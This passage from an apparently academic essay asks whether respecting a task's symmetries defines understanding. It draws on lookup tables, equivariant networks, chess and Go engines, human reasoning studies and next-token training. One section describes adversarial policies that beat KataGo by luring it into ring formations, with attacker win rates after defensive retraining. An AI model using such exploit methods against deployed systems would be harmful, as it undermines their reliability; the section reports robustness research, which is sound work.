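Even inside the model, the requirement is too strong for some tasks. Someone who finds the tallest person by looking for whoever is never the shorter one in a premise may not know who is third, but they still understand the question. The requirement is more plausible as a test of whether someone understands the situation a puzzle describes, and people usually check that by asking further questions.

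### Lookup tables

A lookup table can meet the "all and only" requirement too. Suppose a program rewrites every premise with "taller than", puts the premises in alphabetical order, and looks up the result in a table of answers. Converting each puzzle to a standard form like this is called canonicalisation. Two puzzles have the same standard form exactly when they are rewritings of each other, so the standard form is a maximal invariant. With four fixed names, the table has 24 entries and the program gets all 1,152 puzzles right, but it has no answer for a puzzle that adds a fifth person.

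This program is a counterexample to the output reading on four-person puzzles, even if we add correctness and sensitivity as requirements. It also satisfies the solution reading's equation for reordering and flipping, since neither changes the standard form. But if Ali and Dana swap names, the program looks up a different table entry, whose answer was stored separately. The two answers match only because whoever filled in the table made no mistakes. The fix is to include renaming among the symmetries and require one mechanism to handle the whole orbit.

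But canonicalisation can also solve the puzzle itself. Suppose the program replaces the names with labels as well, so that every four-person puzzle becomes "P1 is taller than P2. P2 is taller than P3. P3 is taller than P4." The table now needs only one entry, P1. But the program has to work out the order of the people to assign the labels, and it has to record who received which label to turn P1 back into a name. So it has solved the puzzle before it consults the table. A table behind a canonicalisation step is therefore a good counterexample only when that step does little of the solving.

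Another repair is to require that the program be short. The table of standard forms needs 24 entries for four people and about 40 million for eleven, while the program that looks for the person who is never shorter stays the same length. This requirement can only apply to programs that solve the task, because the constant function is shorter than either. It also isn't the same as compressing the data as much as possible. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) point out that the shortest description of a picture of a skull might have no separate part for the jaw, though a separate part would make it easy to draw the skull with its mouth open.

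There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to write an eleven-person puzzle with given names, far too many for a language model to store, so a model that does well on a random sample cannot be relying on a table of complete texts. It could still be using a table of 40 million standard forms. With twenty people, that table would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, so success on long puzzles is better evidence that a model isn't using a table than success on short ones.

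### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against a family of behavioural tests of intelligence. His target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. In his thought experiment, programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many strings of letters in that time. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

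When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything.

This machine would pass any test with rewritten height puzzles, because the programmers would have stored a sensible reply to every version. It is therefore a counterexample to the output reading, even when the model's answers are right on every input. The machine fails the solution reading because it stores the answer to each version separately. Block similarly concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. But Block allows that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent,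 and excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a better behavioural test might be enough, and the output reading could still be correct. One obvious behavioural limit is that the machine's stored conversations run out after an hour. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length.

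Nobody could build such a machine, though. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 50 turns, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible series of remarks, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real program that converses well for an hour must therefore work in some other way, so good behaviour is strong evidence against a plain lookup table. But the output reading still fails as a definition, because a definition should also classify machines that nobody can build correctly.

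Block objects that the lookup-table machine's replies only echo its programmers' intelligence. Someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once could copy each one's moves against the other, and the games may be brilliant though the person in the middle needn't be any good at chess. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Someone could also memorise replies in Chinese while understanding only English, a case close to John Searle's Chinese room. In Block's view, a machine whose designers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do however much their parents contributed to it. Block admits to having little more to say about what such a machine would have that the lookup table lacks.

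### Who supplied the symmetry

A designer can also build a symmetry directly into a network. Suppose a network applies the same connections to every premise and adds up the results. The order of the premises then can't affect its output. Its internal computation follows the symmetry too, because reordering the premises reorders the results before the network adds them. This is true whatever values the connections have, so even an untrained network with random connections satisfies the equations of both readings for reordering. That network can't solve the task, which is another reason to require correctness.

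After training, the same network may solve every puzzle, so requiring correctness no longer excludes it. Someone could still object that the designer, not the network, knew that order didn't matter.

The same complaint applies to averaging. Suppose a model gives a fixed answer to each version of a puzzle, and a program runs it on all 48 versions and counts the answers. Starting from a different version only reorders the answers, which doesn't affect the count. The model and program together therefore form a system with an equivariant step followed by an invariant one, as the solution reading requires, so the system passes even if the model is erratic. If the model's most common answer is always right, requiring correctness doesn't exclude the system either.

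Requiring a system to find the symmetry itself would exclude too many cases of understanding. Evolution supplied some of the invariances that people start with, as Nozick's account of science assumes, yet we still generally take people to understand what they see. A child can also understand that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3 after learning the general rule from a teacher. The requirement is a natural one to propose, because it would exclude the designed network and the program that counts votes, and it fits Block's complaint about echoes.

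The requirement also could not distinguish two identical systems. Tong and Pehlevan built a network by hand to judge whether two objects were the same, and training sometimes produced networks with nearly the same connections. If training had produced exactly the same network, the two copies would give the same answers and respond the same way to further training. It would be odd to say that only one of them understood the task.

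The origin of a symmetry is better treated as evidence about what else a system can do. A network that found one symmetry from examples may be able to find another, while a network whose designer built the symmetry in hasn't shown that ability. Block's distinction is also useful here, because a system given a general rule must still apply it to each case, but one given every answer has nothing left to work out. In the voting system, the outside program applies the symmetry, so the system's success is no reason to credit the model inside it with understanding. A model that rewrote a puzzle and compared its answers without being told to would deserve more credit.

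### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull in very different ways. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each neuron also has a value for every pixel, so they could draw a picture of what each neuron computes.

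The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from 15 at a time. The site then changed and combined the small networks behind the chosen pictures to make the next 15. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers but random connections and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

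The skull is almost symmetrical, so swapping left and right should hardly change the colour at any point. In the bred network, the pictures produced by the neurons became symmetrical in the early layers and mostly stayed symmetrical. Different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular for twelve layers, and the two sides matched only in the final output.

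The researchers also varied one connection at a time. In the bred network, changing some connections opened the mouth or closed an eye, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal state a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

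Both networks give practically the same colour for every pixel, but only the bred network's internal computation follows the symmetry, so the networks differ under the solution reading but not under the output reading. Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference affects what a network can learn next, since learning changes connections. This is plausible, but they show only the effect of changing connections and do not teach both networks a new picture.

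Symmetry arose by chance in the bred network's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before the picture looked like a skull, and people kept choosing descendants of the symmetric version. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the two-sided body plan of flatworms, which later animals inherited and elaborated. Because the bred network didn't find its symmetry by itself, requiring a system to do so would deny understanding to the better organised of the two networks.

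### Is the disorder real?

The trained network might be orderly in some other set of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing its internal values along the directions in which they varied most, but the values looked only slightly more organised. They also changed connections in random directions, a test that doesn't favour any particular coordinates. The bred network still produced recognisable variations of the skull, while the trained one produced meaningless distortions. A simple rotation of the coordinates is therefore unlikely to explain why the trained network looks disordered.

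A complicated enough translation of its internal states could make almost any network look orderly. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem about networks that solve a task, are large enough, and lose little information between layers. Under this theorem, every such network implements every algorithm for the task if there are no limits on how we translate its internal states. The researchers who proved it knew these translations existed but struggled to find them in practice.

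Geiger and colleagues accept such a translation as an implementation, but say it may not explain much. A useful translation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child has a general method, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. This supports requiring r(g) to be simple, since a translation contrived for familiar inputs is unlikely to work on new ones. Testing on new inputs helps less with the skull, because the networks have already received every pixel in the picture.

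The experiment is limited as evidence about training in general because the second network saw the whole picture during training, so it could reduce its loss to almost nothing without learning that the two sides matched. Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder with a more standard type of neuron, but accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) later showed that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. Repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, and retraining what was left, reduced one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and gave the remaining neurons clearer and more symmetrical patterns. Other methods that removed as many connections did not have a comparable effect. The best number of layers differed for each picture, and results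 were worse with more or fewer.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also wrote the skull study, penalised a network when a second network failed to compress its internal values. With this penalty, a network learning to draw a butterfly developed more regular and symmetrical internal patterns, although the results varied with the random starting parameters and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate.

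They also trained transformers to divide modulo 97. With the most effective version of the penalty, the typical transformer reached 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems after 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 without the penalty. This suggests that regular internal patterns help a network generalise. But some versions also sped up learning when the second network kept its random starting parameters and learned nothing about the first. Part of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how complicated the internal values can be.

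It is hard to tell how much of this applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but said each time that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They acknowledge that it might have learned one general method of adding or just covered more cases with separate methods, and its better answers alone are not enough to determine which.

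### How often mechanisms differ

Networks with the same score often differ internally, but how much depends on the task, the training and what one measures. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering a value during a delay or keeping track of a position from a series of movements. They measured solution degeneracy, their term for the variation among networks that perform a task equally well, by comparing the networks' connections, how their internal activity changed over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

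Differences in networks' connections exaggerate differences in how they work. Renumbering a network's neurons changes its table of connections but not what it does, so Huang and Rajan used a measure that ignores the numbering. Even by this measure, the networks' connections became less alike as the tasks became harder, while their activity became more alike, presumably because fewer methods worked. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures, once the researchers controlled for how much training changed the networks' internal representations. Penalties that favoured fewer or simpler connections also made the networks more alike.

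These measures are distances, so they don't measure the percentage of networks that use a different mechanism. The result for the shuffling networks is closer to a count, since Wu and colleagues could verify the symmetrical explanation for fewer than half of them.

Harder inputs can reveal some hidden differences between networks. Huang and Rajan's networks all reached nearly the same low error in training but could respond differently to longer sequences. When training changed the internal representations more, the networks' activity on the original task became more alike, but their behaviour on longer sequences became less alike. So an examiner who finds a symmetrical mechanism on short inputs still has to check that it works on long ones, and can't assume that another network with the same design and score has it.

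## Understanding without respecting every symmetry

A system that is always right respects all of a task's symmetries, so any example of understanding without respecting all of them must be a system that makes mistakes but still seems to understand. Chess and Go programs are good candidates because they play far better than people, and people are obvious candidates too.

### Chess engines

The symmetries of chess depend on the position. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires a king and rook on their original squares. A position with no pawns and no castling rights therefore keeps its value under all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Every position also has a symmetry that exchanges the two sides by flipping the board, swapping the colours and letting the other player move.

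Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They rotated and reflected 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. The ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. Leela was more consistent on 400,000 positions from real games, where exchanging the sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 percent of cases. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before rating each position reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

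Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also rates some equivalent positions differently, and Méndez and colleagues reported many such differences in 2023. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced their results but concluded that comparing equivalent positions is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. The original tests used many random positions and let the engine look only five moves ahead for each player. When Martin and colleagues used 21,000 positions from real games and let the engine look twice as far ahead, its ratings of mirrored positions rarely differed by more than 0.3 pawns, the unit in which Stockfish measures an advantage.

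In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish rated White 0.66 pawns ahead. With the sides exchanged, it should have rated Black 0.66 pawns ahead, but it gave 2.17. The two ratings agreed once the engine looked about 25 single moves ahead. Martin and colleagues also gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and in every case the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

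Most of the differences came from the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Mirroring the board changes this order, which in a short search affects which lines of play the engine explores and therefore the rating. When the researchers changed the program so that equivalent moves came in the same order, most of the differences vanished. This is more like running out of time than failing to grasp that one side of the board works like the other. Yet on a strict reading of the definition, Stockfish would not understand chess after a one-second search, even if it played well.

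Language models break the same symmetries far more often. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that six models, mostly running without extended reasoning, scored the two positions in a rotated pair within three pawns of each other at most 10.6 percent of the time. But those models also judged the original positions poorly, so they are not examples of understanding without symmetry.

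### A blind spot in Go

The known weakness of Go programs is harder to excuse. In Go, a player captures connected stones by occupying every empty point next to them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The trained program got KataGo to connect its stones in a ring around some of its opponent's stones, and then captured the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million steps of search for each move.

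KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the later versions defended well against the original attack but not against new variations. One new attacker, which built larger rings, won 56 percent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, the newest they tested. They also trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the last attacker still won 42 percent of its games. In both cases the defending program used 65,536 steps of search per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

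This weakness involves changes to the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, not rotations or reflections of the board. Such variations in the ring and stones are rough symmetries of the problem because they make little difference to how a player should defend. People find the variations about equally easy, and amateurs learn the general idea quickly. But the networks' internal representations didn't seem to carry over smoothly from one variation to the next, so a network that had learned to defend against one kind of ring could lose to another.

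It is more natural to say that KataGo understands most of Go but has a serious gap than to say it understands nothing about the game. The definition allows this description only if understanding comes in degrees and the gap is the range of positions where the program fails to respect the symmetry.

### Content effects in human reasoning

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that how well people reason logically depends on what a problem is about. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people don't choose the 7. The task is much easier when the rule is that beer drinkers must be at least 18 and the cards are replaced by four people in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged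 25 and one aged 16. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Replacing letters and numbers with drinks and ages preserves the logic, so someone who respected the symmetry would make the corresponding choices in both versions.

Content matters even in arithmetic. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* cites an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistakenly think 798 is odd. Many of those who correctly call it even still say it is "less even" than 400.

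The main experiment in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study first released in June 2026, tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday cause and effect. It used 433 very short stories, each with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Some stories, like this one, left out the outcome, and others left out part of the situation that led to it. Each person answered 55 questions.

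People were right 71 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, but their mistakes were less humanlike. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model that scored 61 percent, matched people's answers most closely. Across question types, the correlation between its performance and people's was 0.89.

Details that should have been irrelevant affected people's answers. When the story put coffee on the table and someone turned on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 percent answered correctly. People also did slightly better on questions about compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby object, such as a painting.

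The stew result is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. Someone who turns on a stove when there is stew in the kitchen probably means to heat the stew, so the word "stew" is evidence about what happens next. Replacing "coffee" with "stew" is therefore only a rough symmetry, and some change in the answer is reasonable, but a change this large is hard to justify. This defence applies less to the compass questions, because turning around can't change whether Chicago is to the north.

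Inattention alone did not explain the mistakes. Later in the session, a second group of people were shown the questions they had got wrong a second time. The odds of a wrong answer were nearly four times as high when the first answer had been wrong, and people defended their wrong answers in written explanations.

The study also found that some attention heads inside the models responded mainly to the relation in a story, such as "north of" or "south of", and others mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the landmark was a painting or a mountain. When the content-sensitive heads were switched off, a model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads that tracked the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. So the models represented the abstract relation, but their humanlike answers did not depend mainly on that representation.

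The study concludes from this that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern-matching in both people and models. This is well supported for the models, but the evidence for people is indirect, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons and the study did not disable parts of the participants' brains. Even so, the answers alone are enough to challenge the definition.

If understanding a task requires respecting every one of its symmetries, people often don't understand evenness, compass directions or soup, which is hard to believe of someone who can explain what an even number is. If people can understand a task without respecting every symmetry, a broken symmetry isn't enough to show that a language model lacks understanding. Treating understanding as a matter of degree softens this choice, because someone who is right about coffee and wrong about stew can partly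 understand heating. But the same standard has to apply to models that make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a mistake

One reply is that people can correct themselves. Someone who takes 798 for an odd number will usually change their mind when reminded that only the last digit matters. On this view, understanding a task means being able to recognise its symmetries when it matters, even if quick answers don't always respect them.

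*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* accepts that people can recognize such errors when they reflect. However, its second experiment only repeated the question and asked for a justification, without showing the two equivalent stories side by side. The experiment suggests that asking people to explain their answers is often not enough to make them notice a mistake, but it doesn't show how many would notice if someone pointed out the equivalence.

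When the chess program Stockfish searches for longer, its ratings of equivalent positions converge, which is a kind of self-correction. More search also helps the Go program KataGo against the ring attacks, but the best attackers still win a large share of games even when KataGo searches for a very long time. This is a good reason to treat KataGo's weakness as a gap in understanding and Stockfish's inconsistency as a result of too little search.

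Fluri and colleagues tried something close to pointing out the equivalence to a language model. They asked GPT-4 for the probability of future events, and separately for the probability that the same events would not happen. The two should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9 percent of questions. When they told the model to first write down the opposite question and then answer both together, the failure rate fell to 2.9 percent.

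However, with the same instruction, GPT-4's forecasts for differently worded versions of one question became slightly less consistent, and the share that differed by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Fluri and colleagues also told the model to restate each question in a standard form and answer that instead. This canonicalisation by instruction would have worked if the model had given every wording the same standard form, but the model didn't, and 14.4 percent of the forecasts still differed by more than 0.2.

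Models newer than GPT-4 correct more of their mistakes without help. GPT-5.4, for example, became far more consistent on the puzzles about people in a line when it could reason at length. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning on the questions that people found hardest, which suggests it did extra work where the obvious answer was wrong.

A fair test of correction would also need to include false equivalences. A model that accepts whatever a user tells it will "correct" itself both when the user is right and when the user insists that "Ali is taller than Chen" means the same as "Ali is shorter than Chen". To pass, a model should change its answer only when the user is right, and should apply the correction to new problems of the same kind. People would have to take the same test, since they can be too agreeable as well.

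If the definition asks only for this ability, it no longer excludes most people. But whether a system meets the definition then depends on what it would do after more thought or a hint, and someone has to decide how much of a hint is allowed, because almost anyone could pass with a hint that gives away the answer.

### Tasks with little symmetry

The definition has a different problem with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" A model should give the same answer however the question is worded. But if "France" is changed to "Japan", the answer has to change from "Paris" to "Tokyo", and no one could state a rule for that change without already knowing the capitals. Each country therefore has its own orbit, which contains only different ways of asking about that country.

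A program could handle the wordings by picking out the name of the country, and then look up the capital in a table. Earlier, a table of answers to height puzzles was a counterexample because the answers to different puzzles follow from one rule. The capitals follow from no rule, so a table is the best solution available. If we fix the wording too, the only remaining symmetry is the identity e, which changes nothing, and the definition's equation becomes

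m(e·x) = e·m(x), or simply m(x) = m(x).

Every model satisfies this condition, so the definition only requires a model to solve the task. By that definition, a model understands the task if it gets the capitals right.

A defender can accept this result, because people rarely say that someone understands that Paris is the capital of France, only that they know it. People do talk about understanding when someone knows what a capital is and can say what would follow if the French government moved to Lyon. Questions like these have structure, since the same reasoning would apply if Japan's government moved to Osaka. The definition therefore applies to the concept of a capital but not to the list of capitals, which seems right.

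Chess is a harder case because people do talk about understanding it. A position has at most 16 equivalent versions, from the eight orientations of the board, each with or without the sides exchanged. It has at most four if there are pawns but no castling rights, and only two if there are castling rights. Chess has vastly more positions than that, so even a player who respected every symmetry would still have almost everything about chess to learn.

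Other changes that preserve the value of a position are also hard to find. Moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw. Strong players see that many different positions call for the same plan, but these similarities are approximate, and a large part of skill is recognising the exceptions. The definition's equation therefore covers only a small part of understanding chess.

### Built-in and learned symmetry

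A network may not need a design that guarantees symmetry, even when its task has a large symmetry group. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) compared small models with and without such a design on predicting the result of a robot's action. If the whole scene and the action rotate together, the result should rotate with them.

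Suppose the robot takes action a in situation s, which leads to situation s′. The network has an encoder E that turns each situation into a list of numbers, and it predicts the encoding of the next situation as F(s, a). If the network is equivariant, its error after a rotation g is

‖F(g·s, g·a) − E(g·s′)‖ = ‖r(g)(F(s, a) − E(s′))‖ = ‖F(s, a) − E(s′)‖.

The first step uses equivariance, and the second holds because r(g) rotates the internal numbers and a rotation doesn't change lengths. The error is therefore the same in every orientation, whatever the network has learned. Wang trained the networks on a limited range of orientations, such as a quarter turn, and tested them on the rest. An ordinary network's error in the worst unfamiliar orientation was typically about 17 times its error in the familiar ones on a three-dimensional task, and 11 times on recorded movements of real robot arms.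 The equivariant network's error stayed the same across orientations.

The equivariant networks were also between 4.5 and 7.4 times smaller than the ordinary networks, but the ordinary networks did at least as well on familiar orientations. On the three-dimensional task, the equivariant network was equally mediocre in every direction, with an error of about 0.43 on a scale where always predicting "no change" scores 1. According to Wang, this kind of symmetry extends existing competence to new orientations but does not create it.

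Training on rotated examples gave ordinary networks most of the same benefit. When the examples covered the whole range of rotations, the networks' error in the worst orientation was 1.06 to 1.46 times their error in the familiar ones. They never respected the symmetry exactly, but the smallest gap, 6 percent, wouldn't matter for many purposes. A definition of understanding that separated two networks because of such a small difference alone would be odd.

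Many symmetries in the world are also inexact. Because of gravity, for instance, a tilted robot faces a different problem from an upright one. Wang tested the effect of inexact symmetry by gradually breaking the rotational symmetry of a simulated world. The equivariant network's errors in unfamiliar orientations increased, but stayed below the ordinary network's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.

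Wang ran all these experiments on a laptop, so they can't show what happens in very large models. There is some evidence from a larger system, the Go program KataGo. Its usual network is convolutional, which builds in a symmetry between different parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a transformer designed for images, which has less of this structure. With training, the transformer still reached a professional level, but it also lost to the ring attacks. So the built-in symmetry wasn't necessary for strong play and didn't cause the blind spot.

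### Proof and understanding in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved several major open problems in mathematics. Williamson's list of results includes a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. It also includes a solution of the forced Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems.

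None of these achievements directly shows whether the systems respect symmetries. A proof solves one statement of a problem, but the definition covers every equivalent statement. Changing the letters in a proof can't make it wrong, but a system that found a proof from one statement of a conjecture might not find it from another. Even that might not count against the system's understanding, because mathematicians also depend on a good formulation, and finding one is often most of the work of solving a problem.

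Williamson says that mathematicians have used proof as a stand-in for understanding for centuries, because understanding is hard to assess. The two have gradually separated over the past 50 years. The standard example is the proof of the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof reduced the problem to thousands of cases, and a computer checked them all. The mathematician William Thurston thought that the resulting controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

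This reaction fits the solution reading fairly well. A proof that checks thousands of cases separately is a little like a table with thousands of entries, whereas the short proof about sums of two squares used a symmetry to deal with every case at once. But a proof can use all the obvious symmetry and still be impossible to follow. In 2016, a computer proved that however you colour the whole numbers red or blue, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² will have the same colour. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Swapping red and blue is a symmetry of the problem, but using it would at best halve the work, and a 100-terabyte proof would still be too long for anyone to read.

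Williamson expects increasingly powerful AI systems to produce more proofs that people don't understand. This concern is about human understanding, and leaves open whether the system that found a proof understands it. An example from Williamson's research shows that having a solution can be very different from understanding it. Williamson and colleagues studied the network of all the ways to order n items, where two orders are connected if swapping two items turns one into the other. They wanted to find the largest hypercube, a cube in many dimensions, inside this network.

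The mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. The score was based on the size of the hypercubes each program produced for n from 10 to 50. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that seemed to produce large hypercubes for every n, but the mathematicians didn't know why it worked. They spent several days turning it into a construction that people could follow, and the hypercubes turned out to be within a constant factor of the largest possible size. The program's answers didn't change during those days, so no test of them could have measured what the mathematicians learned.

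## Whether next-token training leads to symmetry-respecting solutions

The next-token training loss compares a model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. It has no term for symmetry and does not depend on how the model reached those probabilities. Many researchers still expect next-token training to produce general methods. They argue that some tokens can be predicted only by working out an answer. They also argue that good prediction is good compression, that a rule covering a whole orbit is shorter than a list of its members, and that training favours short rules.

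### Tokens that take some working out

Williamson gives the example of a proof from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, with one symbol missing from the middle. The symbol almost certainly stands for a point, but the rest of the paragraph doesn't settle which one. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

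The example shows that near-perfect prediction takes some mathematics. Real models are still short of that, although they approach it in a regular way. Williamson gives the usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = L∞ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L∞ is the entropy of the text, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Larger models trained on more text get closer to this entropy. But the formula describes an average over all tokens, and a model can lower that average a lot without learning any geometry. For example, it will often be right if it favours P, the most common name for a point. Even a model that works out the point on this page has handled only one version of the proof, and it might fail if someone renamed the points.

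### Compression and short rules

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that learning to predict is a form of compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so the loss measures the length of the compressed text. Storing the answer to each height puzzle takes 2 bits if the model guesses evenly among four names, but only about 0.015 bits if it gives the right name a probability of 0.99.

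The compressed file also has to include the model, because nobody could unpack the text without it. Suppose a program that solves height puzzles takes up 2,000 bits. It saves nearly 2 bits per puzzle, so including it makes the file smaller after about 1,000 puzzles. A list of answers takes far more space when the orbit is large. An eleven-person puzzle has about 3.7 billion versions, and storing a separate answer to each, at about 3.5 bits, would take 1.6 gigabytes.

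So a general rule compresses far better than a full list. But a list of only the versions that occur in the training text is much shorter, and some bad rules are shorter still. If every puzzle in the text runs from the tallest person down, the first-name rule compresses the answers as well as a method that works for any order, and is a simpler program. Compression favours the shortest rule that fits the text, and that rule solves the task in general only if the text contains enough different versions.

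The loss has no term for the length of the model, so it doesn't imply that training favours short rules. A partial reply is that a compressed text doesn't have to include the network's parameters, because the sender and the receiver can start with identical untrained networks and update them in the same way after each token. The length of the message is then the sum of the losses on each token before the network trains on it, so a network that learns quickly compresses well, however many parameters it has. A network that learns a general rule quickly would therefore score well, but this doesn't explain why gradient descent would find such a rule.

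### Likelihood and truth

Minimising the next-token loss is the same as maximising likelihood, the probability the model gives to the training text. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen, such as a particular person winning the lottery, and a falsehood becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough.

A true relationship can even predict the training data worse than a false one. In the example of causal order described earlier, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the amount of noise e in X₁ and Y varies from place to place. Where e = 3, predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives an average squared error of 9. The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ together is 0.1X₁ + 0.9X₂, which has an error of only 0.9, so maximum likelihood selects it. Where e = 0.5, however, this same combination has an error of about 0.81, while the prediction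 from X₁ alone has an error of 0.25.

Lopez-Paz also points out that loss can get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, giving the right answer a probability of 0.51 on half of them and 0.49 on the other half. Its accuracy is 50 percent and its average loss is 0.69. After more training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on 90 questions but only 0.01 on the other ten. Its accuracy rises to 90 percent, but its average loss also rises, to 1.07, so choosing the version with the lower loss would mean keeping the less accurate one.

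The main counterargument, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges, is that enough data would cover every relationship in every setting, making a separate principle of invariance unnecessary. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new settings. Similarly, correct answers to every version of a height puzzle would be enough to teach the symmetry, but no training text contains all the versions of even one eleven-person puzzle. High likelihood therefore can't guarantee that a model has learned a method that works on new versions, though training may still find one.

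### Equal losses, different models

Two models that give the same probabilities to the training text have the same loss, even if they behave differently on other text. *Position*, by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), demonstrates this with strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The strings follow two rules: they have as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. A string that begins "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model could still follow the first rule by adding "bb", which makes three of each.

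The loss doesn't depend on what a model does after "abaa", even with unlimited training data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine which of several models is correct. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on the strings and then gave it beginnings that broke the second rule. It produced equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7 percent of the time. They trained two more models with an additional objective, which taught one to produce equal numbers after such beginnings and the other to produce unequal numbers. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they produced equal numbers.

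An untrained model never followed the rule on these beginnings, so 43.7 percent is far above chance. The loss cannot explain this result, and researchers attribute such results to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to extend its examples in some ways rather than others. The bias depends on the network's design, starting parameters and training method. Here it favoured the more general rule, but less than half the time.

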